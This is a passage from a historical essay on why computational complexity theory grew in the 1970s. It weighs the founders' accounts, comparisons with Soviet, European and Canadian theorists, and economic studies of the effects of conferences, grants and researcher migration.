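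In SciLogs' *John Hopcroft, Diversity, and One of the First Computer Science Courses*, Hopcroft says he feels lucky and credits Ed McCluskey, who asked him to teach the course. There were so few computer scientists, he says, that he was at the top of the list whenever an important committee needed one, and he had opportunities that come near retirement in most subjects. A young field with vacancies could offer ambitious people chances that mathematics could not. All three publications rely on Hopcroft's own recollections, so they count as one source.

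In his own essay, *The Emergence of Computer Science*, Hopcroft (1989) emphasizes textbooks more than luck. By the mid-1960s, he writes, researchers from many disciplines had produced a large body of results on automata and formal languages, but these were scattered over many journals. He says the lack of a textbook created a "formidable entry barrier" for newcomers and held back the discipline. After Hopcroft taught his course, he and Jeffrey Ullman wrote one.

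On this account, the field already had results but lacked a way for newcomers to enter. The book did not keep researchers in its subject, but it may have helped complexity theory because it taught readers about Turing machines, the usual model for measuring time and memory.

TUHS's *A Summary of the Al Aho Interview* reports that Alfred Aho, who studied at Princeton, noticed after his thesis how many key papers had co-authors at Bell Laboratories. It also reports that John Hopcroft had close connections there. Good papers therefore also showed students in Aho's position where they might work.

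### How often they give each reason

The table sorts the reasons that the four founders give for their own entry into the field or for its growth.

| | Results and ideas | Colleagues and places | Money and jobs | Demand from computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmanis | Turing, Shannon, Yamada's paper | Stearns, freedom at General Electric | Sloan Foundation money for salaries | General Electric's hopes for computers |
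| Karp | Edmonds's idea of a good algorithm, Cook's theorem | Rabin, IBM, Berkeley | none | circuit design, the traveling salesman |
| Cook | Cobham's work on polynomial time, Karp's list of problems | "natural colleagues" in computer science departments | job offers after Berkeley refused him tenure | none |
| Hopcroft | none | McCluskey | a post at Princeton with a course to teach | growing importance of computers |

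All four credit colleagues or places, and each of the other kinds of reason appears in three of the four accounts. Those counts are too close to rank the causes, and four people cannot represent the more than one hundred authors at the 1979 meetings. Rabin and Manuel Blum appear in these accounts mainly as colleagues. Rabin had spoken publicly about the subject before the others, in the first Turing Award lecture on complexity in 1976. Cook (1983) noted this at the start of the second, *An Overview of Computational Complexity*.

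Most entries in the "money and jobs" column are about jobs. Only Hartmanis gives money as a reason for success, and he was talking about Cornell, where as chairman he had to recruit a faculty. He emphasizes ideas and freedom when explaining his years at General Electric, and budgets when explaining his later years as a senior NSF official. He complains that the agency's program managers used too little of their power to decide what to fund. His explanations seem to depend on the job he held in the period he is describing, and most theorists never held a job that made them think about budgets.

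None of the four attributes the growth to a research grant, FOCS or STOC. Karp mentions STOC only in his closing paragraph, as one of the places where he is struck by the quality of the work. Cook said he had a paper at every STOC for about 15 years. Theorists who went every year may have taken the conferences for granted.

Hartmanis had given a similar account thirty years before his 2009 interview. In *Observations about the development of theoretical computer science*, presented at the 1979 FOCS, he offered what he called a subjective history (Hartmanis, 1979). In the abstract he listed the beliefs behind the research, the intellectual environment, and the ideas and contacts that had influenced it.

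### Mahoney's agendas

The historian Michael Mahoney explains the field by its agenda. In *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature*, he defines an agenda as the shared sense that a discipline's members have of what is to be done. It covers which questions to answer, which matter most, how hard they are and where the answers will lead. Students learn a discipline by learning its agenda. People gain standing by solving problems that their colleagues consider important, and the most significant solutions are those that raise new questions.

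Mahoney argues that a new discipline can form when the research agendas of older ones lead to the same problem. His main example is automata theory. Electrical engineers studying circuits with memory and logicians asking what networks of idealized nerve cells could compute both arrived at the finite automaton. In 1956, E. F. Moore's paper on sequential machines and Stephen Kleene's on nerve nets appeared in the same volume, but neither took account of the other. Rabin and Dana Scott connected the two lines of work in 1959.

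Marcel-Paul Schützenberger then contributed algebra that he had first applied to codes, and the linguist Noam Chomsky contributed a classification of grammars. Seymour Ginsburg and Gordon Rice showed that one of Chomsky's classes described parts of the programming language Algol. Theoretical computer science formed out of such exchanges between fields, and by 1970 it had its own research agenda.

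Mahoney's view differs from the discovery explanation because shared problems come before famous results. In his account, the finite automaton mattered because several groups already had a use for it, and a theorem that answered nobody's question would have attracted no one. His view also differs from the institutional explanation because posts and grants do not by themselves give people a common set of problems. But a field's agenda is partly social, since colleagues decide which solutions earn recognition.

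In 1961 and 1962 John McCarthy set out goals for a mathematical theory of computation, such as a theory of when two programs are equivalent, and dismissed most current work on automata as "beside the point". According to Mahoney, he won little support in the United States, but researchers took up his program in Europe, where people were already trying to give programming languages such as Algol 60 a precise meaning. This fits the idea that a research agenda spreads among people whose own work already leads to it. Differences in available posts and money might also explain part of the contrast, but Mahoney does not compare them.

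Mahoney mentions complexity theory only in passing, but his account fits it well. In Karp's lecture, combinatorial optimization and logic meet on the same hard problems. Karp also drew a map of the subject as a jigsaw puzzle and said of its more distant pieces that NP-completeness "does bring them all together" (*Communications of the ACM*, February 1986). Cook's theorem also raised many new questions, because researchers could now ask whether any given problem in NP was NP-complete.

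The claim that the field grew because it had an agenda is hard to test. If historians recognize an agenda only by the people who gathered around it, the claim explains little. Testing it would require evidence from before the growth, such as lists of open problems or examination syllabuses from the late 1960s. An agenda also does not determine how many people can work on it. Twenty theorists could have shared complexity theory's questions as easily as several hundred, and the field needed money for salaries to reach the larger number.

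### Wegner's decades

In 1976 the computer scientist Peter Wegner wrote that researchers had approached computing mainly as a natural science in the 1950s, as mathematics in the 1960s and as engineering in the 1970s.

Complexity theory made its largest gains at FOCS and STOC in the early 1970s, during what Wegner classed as the discipline's engineering decade. If the outlook of the whole discipline had controlled the growth of its parts, complexity theory should have done best in the 1960s, his mathematical decade, and suffered in the 1970s. FOCS also moved in the opposite direction to Wegner's sequence, since it dealt mostly with circuits in the 1960s and dropped them in the 1970s.

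Wegner may have been right about computing as a whole, since most of the decade's new researchers probably worked outside theory. But the Feldman report's warning about experimental research is hard to reconcile with a decade of engineering, at least in universities. Wegner was also writing several years before the decade ended. Even if he was right about the majority's outlook, a small specialty can grow quickly while most of the discipline is interested in something else.

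### How far to trust the founders

Historians and journalists mostly interview people who succeeded. As a student, Cook read an influential thesis by James Bennett of Princeton. The two never met, and Cook thought Bennett had left academia right after finishing his degree. Someone like Bennett might be able to say whether talented people left because they could not find academic posts. Turing Award lecturers won the prize for their results, so they naturally talk about those.

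Participants' answers also depend on the interviewer's questions. A note introducing a condensed version of the Frana interview describes the Charles Babbage Institute's collection of some 400 interviews on the history of computing. Researchers conducted most of them for particular projects, which often suggested the questions. Frana raised Cook's research grants once, mentioning several from Canada's National Research Council (a public funder, separate from the American body of the same name) along with his promotion to full professor. Cook answered "Yes", and they moved on to his awards.

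Other interviews are no more informative about the 1970s. In *An interview with the 1986 A. M. Turing Award recipients*, published in the Communications of the ACM, Hopcroft and Robert Tarjan discussed funding in the 1980s and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for missile defense. None of the 22 topics listed for the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Richard Karp* concerns grants, posts or conferences. When interviewers don't ask about money, the founders' silence is weak evidence that it did not matter.

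Hartmanis recalled that early theory was largely about switching circuits, and that researchers then moved on to formal languages, Turing machines, algorithms and complexity. The conference programs show much the same sequence. He also remembered first presenting his work with Stearns in public at the 1964 symposium, and theirs is the only complexity paper on that program. He had little reason to distort these details.

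Participants and historians differ on funding. An NSF grant partly supported Karp's 1972 paper on reducibility, but he does not mention it in his lecture. The NSF also supported Hartmanis's research at Cornell, but in the published interview he names only the Sloan Foundation as a funder of his department. The editor condensed that interview heavily, so the omission may not be his. Neither case shows that the NSF grant was necessary, but a history based only on the founders' accounts would leave out the NSF almost entirely.

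The founders' accounts also leave it unclear how Karp learned of Cook's theorem, which matters for judging the conferences' role. The historian Frana suggested to Cook that Karp had gone home from the 1971 STOC and looked at these problems more carefully, and Cook agreed. Cook may have accepted the suggestion without remembering this himself. Karp says that he saw the connection "upon reading Cook's paper" and does not mention hearing the talk. Even if Karp only read the paper, he read it in the proceedings of a conference that was then two years old.

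## The same ideas in the Soviet Union, Western Europe and Canada

Karp learned of Cook's theorem through an American conference, either from the talk or from the proceedings. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, reached the same idea at about the same time, but the Soviet Union had no such conference. If the idea alone was enough to make complexity theory grow, the field should have grown there too. Western Europe and Canada are also useful comparisons, because European theorists could read Cook's paper as soon as it appeared and Cook worked at a Canadian university.

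### Levin's two pages

Soviet mathematicians had argued since the 1950s about which problems can be solved only by trying every possibility, a method they called *perebor*. In 1971 Levin spoke at two seminars in Moscow and one in Leningrad about "universal" search problems, which Americans would call NP-complete. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973) set out the results in two pages. The journal received the note in June 1972 and printed it more than a year later, under "Correspondence".

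Levin listed six universal problems, among them satisfiability and a puzzle about filling a grid with numbers when the border is given. Some of the six also appear among Karp's 21. Levin required more of a reduction than Karp did. A reduction from one problem to another had to translate solutions as well as questions, so that a solution to the second problem could be converted into a solution to the first.

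Levin also stated a theorem that neither Cook nor Karp had. For every search problem, one method exists that no other beats by more than a constant factor, apart from a polynomial amount of extra time. It runs all possible programs side by side and checks each answer. Anatol Slissenko, who ran the complexity seminar in Leningrad, heard this from Levin and was impressed, but he doubted that the method deserved to be called optimal. In *Leningrad/St. Petersburg (1961–1998)*, he points out that the constant grows exponentially with the length of the rival program. For a rival only 1,000 bits long, the constant could have about 300 digits.

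The best account of how Soviet theorists received this work is *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (1984) by Boris Trakhtenbrot, who led complexity research in Novosibirsk, Siberia, until he emigrated to Israel in 1980. Trakhtenbrot writes that theorists in Moscow and Leningrad appreciated the results, but that the results did not cause the sensation that Karp's paper caused in the United States. When Levin lectured in Novosibirsk in April 1972, the audience recognized that something very important was happening.

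| | Cook | Levin |
|---|---|---|
| First talks | STOC, May 1971 | seminars in Moscow and Leningrad, 1971 |
| First printed | May 1971 | third quarter of 1973 |
| Next major step by someone else | Karp's list, March 1972 | none comparable in the Soviet Union |
| Known across the border | in the Soviet Union, 1973 at the earliest | in the West, still "not too clear" in 1984 |

In March 1973 Soviet theorists met at Tsakhkadzor, Armenia, for a conference honoring Kolmogorov's seventieth birthday. The audience had still not heard of Cook's or Karp's papers. Trakhtenbrot found the English version of Levin's note awkward and confusing, and reprinted it with corrections in 1984.

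The Soviet response may have been slow because there was no Soviet paper like Karp's, rather than because of institutions such as conferences. Trakhtenbrot says that Americans, too, appreciated Cook's ideas fully only after Karp had applied them to many familiar problems. Levin's note gave a lemma but no worked reductions for its six problems, and most readers could not have used it to prove the same result for a seventh. But this would explain the delay only until about 1973, when Karp's paper also became available in the Soviet Union.

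### Seminars, posts and degrees

Soviet theorists had different institutions from the Americans, mainly the weekly seminar. According to Slissenko, seminars had no money, and the host institute gave them only a room. Still, people came from other cities to speak at the good ones. A talk at a leading seminar counted as recognition, and doctoral candidates had to give one.

Seminar participants also checked proofs, much as referees do. Gennady Makanin presented his method for deciding whether certain equations between strings have solutions to a joint seminar on logic and complexity in Leningrad. The participants found a serious gap in the eighth hour of his talks. A prestigious journal had already accepted the paper, and Makanin added the repair in a footnote. A twenty-minute conference talk would have been too short for such scrutiny. But each seminar reached only people in one city, and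 Slissenko says that joint research with people elsewhere was very difficult. Soviet theorists held their first workshop on computational complexity in 1980, eleven years after the first STOC.

Soviet research posts were in some ways better than American ones. Staff at the institutes of the Academy of Sciences did not have to teach and held their posts for terms of up to five years, after which a council decided whether to re-elect them. Trakhtenbrot had such a post in Novosibirsk from 1960 and also lectured at the university, where he recruited students. Levin worked at the Academy's Institute for Information Transmission Problems in Moscow. His patron Kolmogorov, one of the most respected mathematicians in the country, submitted Levin's note *The concept of a random sequence* to the Academy's journal.

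Levin did not have a doctorate because the council of the mathematical institute in Novosibirsk had turned down his thesis. Trakhtenbrot attributes the decision to political accusations, while Slissenko calls the council anti-Semitic and says he had warned Levin about it. Both explanations could be true. Slissenko adds that the decision forced Levin to emigrate to the United States, and that Levin later said he was thankful for it.

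Other complexity theorists had similar trouble. Trakhtenbrot's student Mikhail Dekhtiar failed his thesis defense, which Trakhtenbrot blames on anti-Jewish feeling, and the authorities reconsidered only after prominent mathematicians protested. Opponents delayed the higher doctorate of another Trakhtenbrot student, Janis Barzdin, for years. Two colleagues, Ershov and Tarasenko, agreed to be the official supervisors of some of Trakhtenbrot's students so that the students' connection with him would not endanger their careers, according to a footnote in *Boris A. Trakhtenbrot*, a list of his students and publications.

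Degrees and titles determined pay and promotion in the Soviet Union, so a theorist without a degree was worse off there than an American theorist without a grant, who still had a university salary. By 1969 Slissenko had solved a well-known problem by showing that a certain type of machine can recognize palindromes as fast as it reads them, but he remained a junior researcher until 1977.

### The standing of the subject

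In the early 1950s Soviet officials called cybernetics, the name under which theorists studied computing, a "pseudo-science", and mathematical logic a "bourgeois idealistic distortion". In *From Logic to Theoretical Computer Science*, Trakhtenbrot recalls moving in December 1950 to a teachers' college in the provincial city of Penza, where he gave his fellow mathematicians a talk on algorithms and formal systems. Some of them accused him of philosophical idealism, a dangerous charge while Stalin was alive. Mathematicians in Moscow defended him, but he had hardly any time for research for about two years. Attitudes changed as people became excited about computers, and by 1960 he was helping to build a department of theoretical cybernetics.

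The later opposition came from within cybernetics. Sergei Yablonski, a leading specialist in switching circuits, conjectured in the early 1950s that nobody could find the smallest circuit for a function without exhaustive search. In 1959 he claimed to have proved that exhaustive search was unavoidable for the related task of producing, for more and more inputs, a function that needs nearly as large a circuit as any function with that many inputs. He proved that every function can be made from such functions by fixing some inputs, reordering them, or adding and dropping irrelevant ones, and concluded that any method for the task must in effect examine every function.

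Trakhtenbrot objected that Yablonski's theorem does not account for speed. A simple machine can print, at one bit per step, a sequence of functions that also generates all the others. If that counts as exhaustive search, then exhaustive search can be easy, which is the opposite of what people meant by the term. But Yablonski's former students said publicly that he had settled the question, and he gained influential positions in the bodies that coordinated mathematical research.

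Trakhtenbrot's group thought the answer lay in counting a machine's steps. Yablonski's circle was hostile to this approach because its proofs relied on diagonalization, a logician's technique that constructs an artificial problem to defeat every fast method. They wanted results on natural problems, and Trakhtenbrot conceded that his side had none. Cook, Karp and Levin connected the approach to natural problems. As far as Trakhtenbrot knew, the Soviet critics never responded to this work. The discovery had a ready audience in the Soviet Union, but some of the country's most powerful mathematicians had committed themselves to a different answer.

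### Travel and translation

Trakhtenbrot first traveled abroad in 1967, aged 46, and visited the West only after he emigrated. Slissenko's first trip abroad was to a 1979 conference in Czechoslovakia. In the 1980s the regional Party committee refused to let him attend a meeting in Italy, even though the organizers had found money for all his expenses.

Foreign visitors had difficulties too. In 1979 Hartmanis missed his flight out of Leningrad on the day his visa expired. No hotel would take him, so he slept on an airport bench while guards watched him.

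Some information got through anyway. Albert Meyer of MIT regularly mailed the proceedings of the main conferences to both Trakhtenbrot and Slissenko. One member of the Leningrad seminar could present a whole volume of STOC or FOCS in one or two sessions. Slissenko translated the 1974 textbook by Aho, Hopcroft and Ullman, which has a chapter on NP-completeness. He says that even decades later, more foreign scientific books were available in Russian than in French.

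Less research passed from the Soviet Union to the West than the other way. In 1967 Trakhtenbrot wrote 258 pages of lecture notes on complexity, including a "gap" theorem like the one Borodin presented at the first STOC two years later. Manuel Blum passed the notes to Meyer, who had them translated but decided around 1972 that they were out of date and never finished revising them. Meyer later called this a "youthful misjudgment".

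The two groups nevertheless kept finding the same things. Grigori Tseitin, a 19-year-old student in Leningrad, proved early results on computing time in 1956, before anyone in the West, but did not publish them. Dekhtiar proved in 1969 that, for machines that can consult a certain outside source of answers, finding a solution can be strictly harder than checking one. American theorists announced a similar result in 1975. Evidently, a few people with good teachers and a seminar could make such discoveries without conferences, grants or large departments.

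### The decade after 1973

Soviet researchers did little follow-up work, though some of it was excellent. In 1979 Leonid Khachian published a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming, the problem of meeting a set of linear constraints, which Karp had listed as unclassified. In 1973, while still an undergraduate, Dmitri Grigoriev found new lower bounds on the time and memory needed to multiply matrices, but he did not publish them until 1976. Sergei Maslov proposed an unusual method for solving satisfiability in the early 1980s. Vladimir Sazonov studied whether standard axioms can settle P versus NP, and in 1980 he published his own version of Levin's optimal search because the Novosibirsk group had never seen the original.

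Neither memoir describes anything like the American rush to classify problems that filled Garey and Johnson's book. Levin published mainly on other subjects. His titles for 1973–76 in Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical journals, are mostly about randomness, information and the complexity of individual objects. The index lists 21 papers that cite his note on search problems, but it surely misses most Western articles, so the count is a poor measure of his influence.

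Both memoirs describe their authors' own circles, and theorists elsewhere, in Kiev for example, may have done more than either author mentions. A count of Soviet papers on NP-completeness by year would be better evidence. But both memoirs describe people leaving the subject. Trakhtenbrot writes that many who had worked on complexity, including himself, moved into the theory of programming, and that the participants in his story ended up on different continents. Tseitin stopped coming to the Leningrad seminar in 1973, after presenting a paper by Stockmeyer and Meyer whose ideas he had known for a long time. Grigoriev guessed that Tseitin had seen that the West was "strong by its mass research" and that a brilliant individual could not compete.

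Slissenko names a lack of students and young researchers as the main difficulty of his Leningrad seminar in the later 1970s, when its working group had four members. American departments, by contrast, had more students than they could teach. Even if only a small fraction of new American doctorates in computer science were in theory, the United States had far more people available to classify new problems.

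The Soviet case therefore counts against the view that a good idea and capable theorists are enough for quick growth, but it cannot show which missing condition mattered most. The country lacked an open conference and a large influx of students, officials blocked degrees and travel, and some of the best people emigrated. Computers were also so scarce that in 1963 Slissenko's group had to travel two days by train to Penza to run its programs. Fewer computers presumably meant fewer engineers asking whether their scheduling problems were hard, so the Soviet lag would also be expected if practical demand drove the field's growth.

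### ICALP and the European association

Western European theorists founded the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science in 1972. Its general theory conference, the International Colloquium on Automata, Languages and Programming (ICALP), first met that July at Rocquencourt, near Paris, on the site of a French state institute for computing research. It met again in Saarbrücken in 1974 and in Edinburgh in 1976, and then every year. The first ICALP came three years after the first STOC and about a year after Cook's paper. Few people had heard of NP-completeness when the organizers were planning the conference, so they could hardly have created it in response.

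Two of the three subjects in the conference's name were disappearing from the American meetings. Maurice Nivat, a language theorist, edited the first proceedings. The 1972 program did include complexity, such as a paper by Claus-Peter Schnorr on whether speed-up results matter to programmers. Determining how far the conference leaned toward languages and semantics, and for how long, would require sorting its papers by the rule used for FOCS and STOC.

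Much of the best-known European work was about programs. The National Research Council credits Anthony Hoare in Belfast with developing the idea that one can prove a program correct, and Edsger Dijkstra in Eindhoven with naming "structured programming", the discipline of writing programs in a form that people can reason about. The central tool for such proofs is the invariant, a statement that remains true each time a loop repeats. For a program that adds up a list, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. This is true at the start, when both are zero, and each step preserves it, so at the end the total is the sum of the whole list. One must also prove that the loop eventually stops.

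Europeans could read Cook and Karp without difficulty, travel to American meetings and hold university posts, yet their main theory conference kept a strong interest in automata, languages and semantics. This suggests that theorists' choice of problems depends a good deal on the subjects already established where they work, and not only on new theorems. In Europe these subjects included Schützenberger's algebra of languages and the effort to give Algol 60 an exact meaning.

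However, the two continents were not independent of each other. American language theorists who no longer got papers into FOCS could send them to ICALP, and Europeans could send complexity results to STOC. Wolfgang Paul, a German, published his lower bound on circuits at an American meeting in 1975. Such choices would make the papers at ICALP lean more toward languages, and those at FOCS and STOC more toward complexity, than the work of European and American theorists as a whole. Europe also had many national systems of posts and grants and no single funder comparable to the NSF, so a difference in subject cannot be traced to any one institution.

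### Toronto

In Canada, the University of Toronto set up a graduate department of computer science in 1964, a year before Cornell's. Cook had been there less than a year when he presented his theorem, so the department deserves credit mainly for keeping him in research, and much less for the idea.

Frana's interview gives no amounts or dates for Cook's awards from Canada's National Research Council, but a grant awarded after he arrived in Toronto could have paid for little of the 1971 paper. It could have supported his later work, including his students. Cook and his student Robert Reckhow presented work on the length of logical proofs at the 1974 STOC. Tseitin had published a pioneering paper on that subject in 1968 but soon turned to other things, while in Toronto it became a lasting line of research. The idea was Soviet and the follow-up took place elsewhere, though this is only one case.

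Cook presented his theorem at a conference in Shaker Heights, Ohio, a short trip from Toronto, and the proceedings were ready for the meeting. Within ten months Meyer and Fischer had taught the result at MIT and Karp had presented his list. Levin's note took more than ten months to get from the editors to print. Cook needed no permission to travel, wrote in the language of most of his readers and already knew many of them from Berkeley.

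STOC therefore did more than anything in Canada to spread the ideas quickly. Canadian researchers could rely on American conferences as long as the border was open. Since Canadian theory never had to grow without American institutions, the comparison is almost no help in judging whether it would have. Most of Canada's leading theorists had trained in the United States, including Cook, Borodin and Jack Edmonds, who moved to the University of Waterloo in 1969. While the Soviet Union was driving its own researchers away, Canada was recruiting established ones from abroad.

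## Measured effects of conferences, grants and jobs in other sciences

Complexity theory grew only once, so we cannot tell from its history how it would have fared without STOC or the NSF. Economists have estimated the effects of meetings, grants and newcomers in other sciences, mostly by using natural experiments, which are events that change one condition for some researchers but not for others.

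### A conference cancelled by a hurricane

The American Political Science Association (APSA) cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The program was already complete, with about 3,000 papers, so economists could see what happened to work that scholars had prepared but never presented there.

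To measure the loss, de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, collected 29,142 papers from the 2009–2012 programs of the APSA meeting and the Midwest Political Science Association meeting, a similar event that went ahead every year. They took the change in the APSA papers' success between the earlier years and 2012, and subtracted the change in the Midwest papers' success over the same period. This difference-in-differences estimate removes anything that affected both meetings equally, such as a bad year for political science.

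Cancelling the 2012 meeting lowered a paper's chance of being cited within four years by 5.7 percentage points. Only 14.5 percent of the 2012 papers were cited in that time, so holding the meeting would have raised the chance by about 39 percent. The standard error, which measures how far chance alone might shift an estimate, was 2.8 points, so the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. When de Leon and McQuillin kept only papers whose authors had similar records at the two meetings, the estimate was 4.7 points with a standard error of 3.6, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When they compared papers by the same author, it was 9.1 points. The evidence that the cancellation reduced citations is fairly good, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

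Meetings had no clear measured effect on a paper's chance of collecting five or more citations over four years. They seem to save some papers from being ignored entirely, but the evidence that they produce influential papers is much weaker.

The benefits went mainly to people with few or no publications and to those outside the ten top-ranked universities. The meeting apparently helped them with the work itself. Two years later, the papers from the cancelled meeting were less likely to be online in any form, which suggests that some authors had dropped their projects. Better-known authors instead lost citations from the other people in their session. FOCS and STOC in the 1970s had many newcomers, the group that gained most in political science.

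### Who works with whom

The same hurricane also reduced collaboration. Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm*, followed 17,467 political scientists from the two meetings and looked for later joint papers, excluding those on the programs. The cancellation lowered a participant's chance of later writing with another participant, typically about 15.6 percent, by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.9). In relative terms, a meeting that takes place raises the chance by about 18 percent.

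A simpler calculation from the same data gives 76 lost collaborations. Campos and colleagues counted pairs of co-authors, so one paper by three participants adds three to the total. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* instead reported the 76 as missing joint papers, 548 where one would expect 624.

The missing partnerships were mostly between people at different universities who worked on closely related topics. The chance of writing with someone in the same program theme fell by about half. Being scheduled in the same session made no detectable difference. Theorists at small departments also had to look to other universities for people working on closely related topics.

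However, the cancellation had almost no measurable effect on the number of papers people published. The estimated loss was 0.01 papers per person over two years, with a standard error of 0.02. Participants had averaged 1.32 papers in the five years before a meeting, or about half a paper in two years, so the data rule out a loss of much more than a tenth of their usual output. People who missed the meeting seem to have found co-authors elsewhere. Job interviews at the APSA meeting were also cancelled, which could have affected the results, but candidates that year were just as likely to find academic posts as those of the years before and after.

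At Harvard Medical School, Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers to rooms for a 90-minute discussion during an event about a grant competition. According to Campos and colleagues, participants were afterwards 75 percent more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. This effect is much larger than the APSA's, perhaps because the groups were small and had a common purpose. But it shows whom people chose as partners, and is little evidence of whether they did more research.

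There is better evidence that a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors led to extra research. Blau and colleagues (2010) also assigned places at random, and the women who attended went on to publish more and win more grants. Small meetings for people early in their careers may therefore do more than large general ones.

The evidence that TheoryNet, the NSF's electronic mail service for theorists, was beneficial rests on one official's recollection. Campos and colleagues cite two studies that found substantial increases in collaboration between universities after they joined Bitnet, an early computer network. These findings make the official's claim more believable, though Bitnet arrived after complexity theory had risen at the conferences.

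### Winning or narrowly missing a grant

Grant winners publish more than unsuccessful applicants, but they might have done so without the grant, since reviewers try to pick the better researchers. To separate the two effects, economists compare applicants just above a funding cut-off with those just below it. Their applications are probably about equally good, so a later difference in how much they publish is likely to come from the money.

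Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, used this approach on applications for standard research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. Unsuccessful applicants evidently published about 14 papers in that time. Jacob and Lefgren think that the market for research money is competitive, so a scientist who is refused one grant finds another. If so, 7 percent is the effect of one particular grant on a scientist who can get other funding, and the effect of having any funding at all may be far larger.

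Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that grants from Chile's national science fund raised the number of publications but not their quality. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, a study of medical researchers in Russia, found no effect on articles, citations or progress to the higher doctorate. It also reviews earlier studies, none of which assigned grants at random. In one of them, physicists with grants gained six more articles than rejected applicants. Because results range from no effect to six more articles, the average is a poor guide to the effect of an NSF theory grant in 1973.

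In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used the NIH's targeted funding, which is reserved for particular topics, to estimate how much money it takes to draw a scientist to a new subject. He found that even a small change of direction requires a substantial sum, although he notes that governments often assume scientists will simply follow the money. The NSF's small theory grants could hardly have persuaded many automata theorists to change subjects. Doctoral students are much cheaper to redirect because they have no subject to give up, but the grants supported few of them.

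### Soviet mathematicians after 1992

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians moved abroad. About 30 percent settled in the United States, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2012), which first circulated the main study of their effects. The emigrants, some of them among the best mathematicians in the world, suddenly added many people to a field with a roughly fixed number of posts.

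In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used authorship records for every mathematics paper over some 70 years to compare American mathematicians in fields where Soviet researchers had published heavily with those in fields where they had not. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked on different things during decades of Soviet isolation. Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Americans who studied integral equations therefore met many more new competitors and new ideas after 1992 than American statisticians did.

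After the émigrés arrived, American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with theirs published less. They were also less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total amount of American mathematics grew much. They attribute this to limited posts and limited attention from readers, which the émigrés had to share with the mathematicians already there.

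Testimony gave a different impression. The Harvard statistician Persi Diaconis told The New York Times in 1990 that the Soviet visitors had been "fantastic". He was probably right about their ideas, but reporters seldom interview the people harmed by an influx of talent, such as a young mathematician who leaves research. The accounts of complexity theory's founders may be one-sided for the same reason.

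The result resembles what happened at FOCS and STOC, where complexity theorists gained places that language theorists lost. But computer science departments in the 1970s had more vacancies than candidates, unlike American mathematics departments in the 1990s. So mathematicians who moved into theoretical computer science could add to the field without taking anyone's job, even if they competed for places on conference programs.

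Borjas and Doran cite Fabian Waldinger's studies of Germany after the Nazis drove out many leading scientists. The doctoral students they left behind suffered, but their former colleagues did not become less productive. This suggests that leading scientists matter more to their students than to their colleagues, which would make Cornell, MIT and Berkeley important mainly as places that trained students.

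Borjas and Doran also attribute a subject's success in one country and not another mostly to accidents of history, and less to state funding. Andrei Kolmogorov drew talented students into probability and related subjects in Moscow for four decades, and the United States had no one in quite the same role. American topologists around John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed their subject to a level that the Soviet Union never matched. By this reasoning, a few founders at the right universities could have started complexity theory with modest help from a grant program, though they still needed posts from which to recruit.

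### Science cut off by the First World War

The war and its aftermath kept scientists on opposing sides from meeting and delayed the delivery of foreign journals. Iaria and colleagues (2018), cited by de Leon and McQuillin, found that this break reduced both the flow of knowledge between countries and scientists' productivity. The break is a closer parallel to the situation of Soviet complexity theorists than a hurricane is, because it lasted years and affected whole countries.

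Meetings and journals broke down at the same time, so the study cannot separate the damage done by each. The Soviet case separates them slightly better, because complexity theorists there kept up with American results through mailed proceedings, yet their groups stayed small. This may be evidence that print spreads ideas well enough but that a field needs something else to grow, though Soviet theorists lacked many things besides travel.

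### A rough calculation for 1971 to 1975

The programs of FOCS and STOC had seven papers on complexity in 1971 and 27 in 1975. Suppose that complexity theorists had no useful meetings or grants in 1971 and then gained both. Three generous assumptions turn the estimates above into a prediction:

- Each of the two yearly meetings raises output by 18 percent, as if every extra collaboration were an extra paper. The political scientists' total output hardly changed, so this is too high.
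- A grant raises output by another 7 percent.
- The effects multiply.

The prediction for 1975 is 7 × 1.18 × 1.18 × 1.07, or about 10 papers. Because the estimate for collaboration is uncertain, the boost per meeting could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 36 percent, which gives the range in the table. The last calculation assumes that the meetings' boost repeats each year for four years, because each year's extra work attracts more people, who also benefit from the meetings.

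| Assumption | Complexity papers in 1975 |
|---|---|
| One boost, 4.5 percent per meeting | 8 |
| One boost, 18 percent per meeting | 10 |
| One boost, 36 percent per meeting | 14 |
| 18 percent per meeting, repeated every year | 28 |
| Actual number | 27 |

A single boost accounts for about a sixth of the increase at the central estimate and a third at most. A repeated boost matches the record almost exactly, but none of the studies shows that such a boost repeats, and the same calculation fails badly for other subjects. Automata theorists, for example, attended the same meetings and could apply to the same NSF program. Their papers fell from 18 in 1971 to seven in 1975, whereas the single boost predicts 27 for 1975 and the repeated boost predicts 72, more than both conference programs could hold.

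Conditions that help all subjects equally don't change their shares. Complexity theory had 14 percent of the papers in 1971. The same share in 1975 would have been about eight papers, but it had 27. Something particular to complexity theory must account for most of the other 19. Cook's and Karp's results are the obvious candidate, although much of the 1975 work was on questions older than theirs.

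Meetings could still have sped up a change that had another cause. Without STOC, Karp might have seen Cook's theorem a year or two later, and the rise of complexity theory might have come in 1977 instead of 1975. This is a guess, but these studies make such an effect plausible.

### Why the estimates may not carry over

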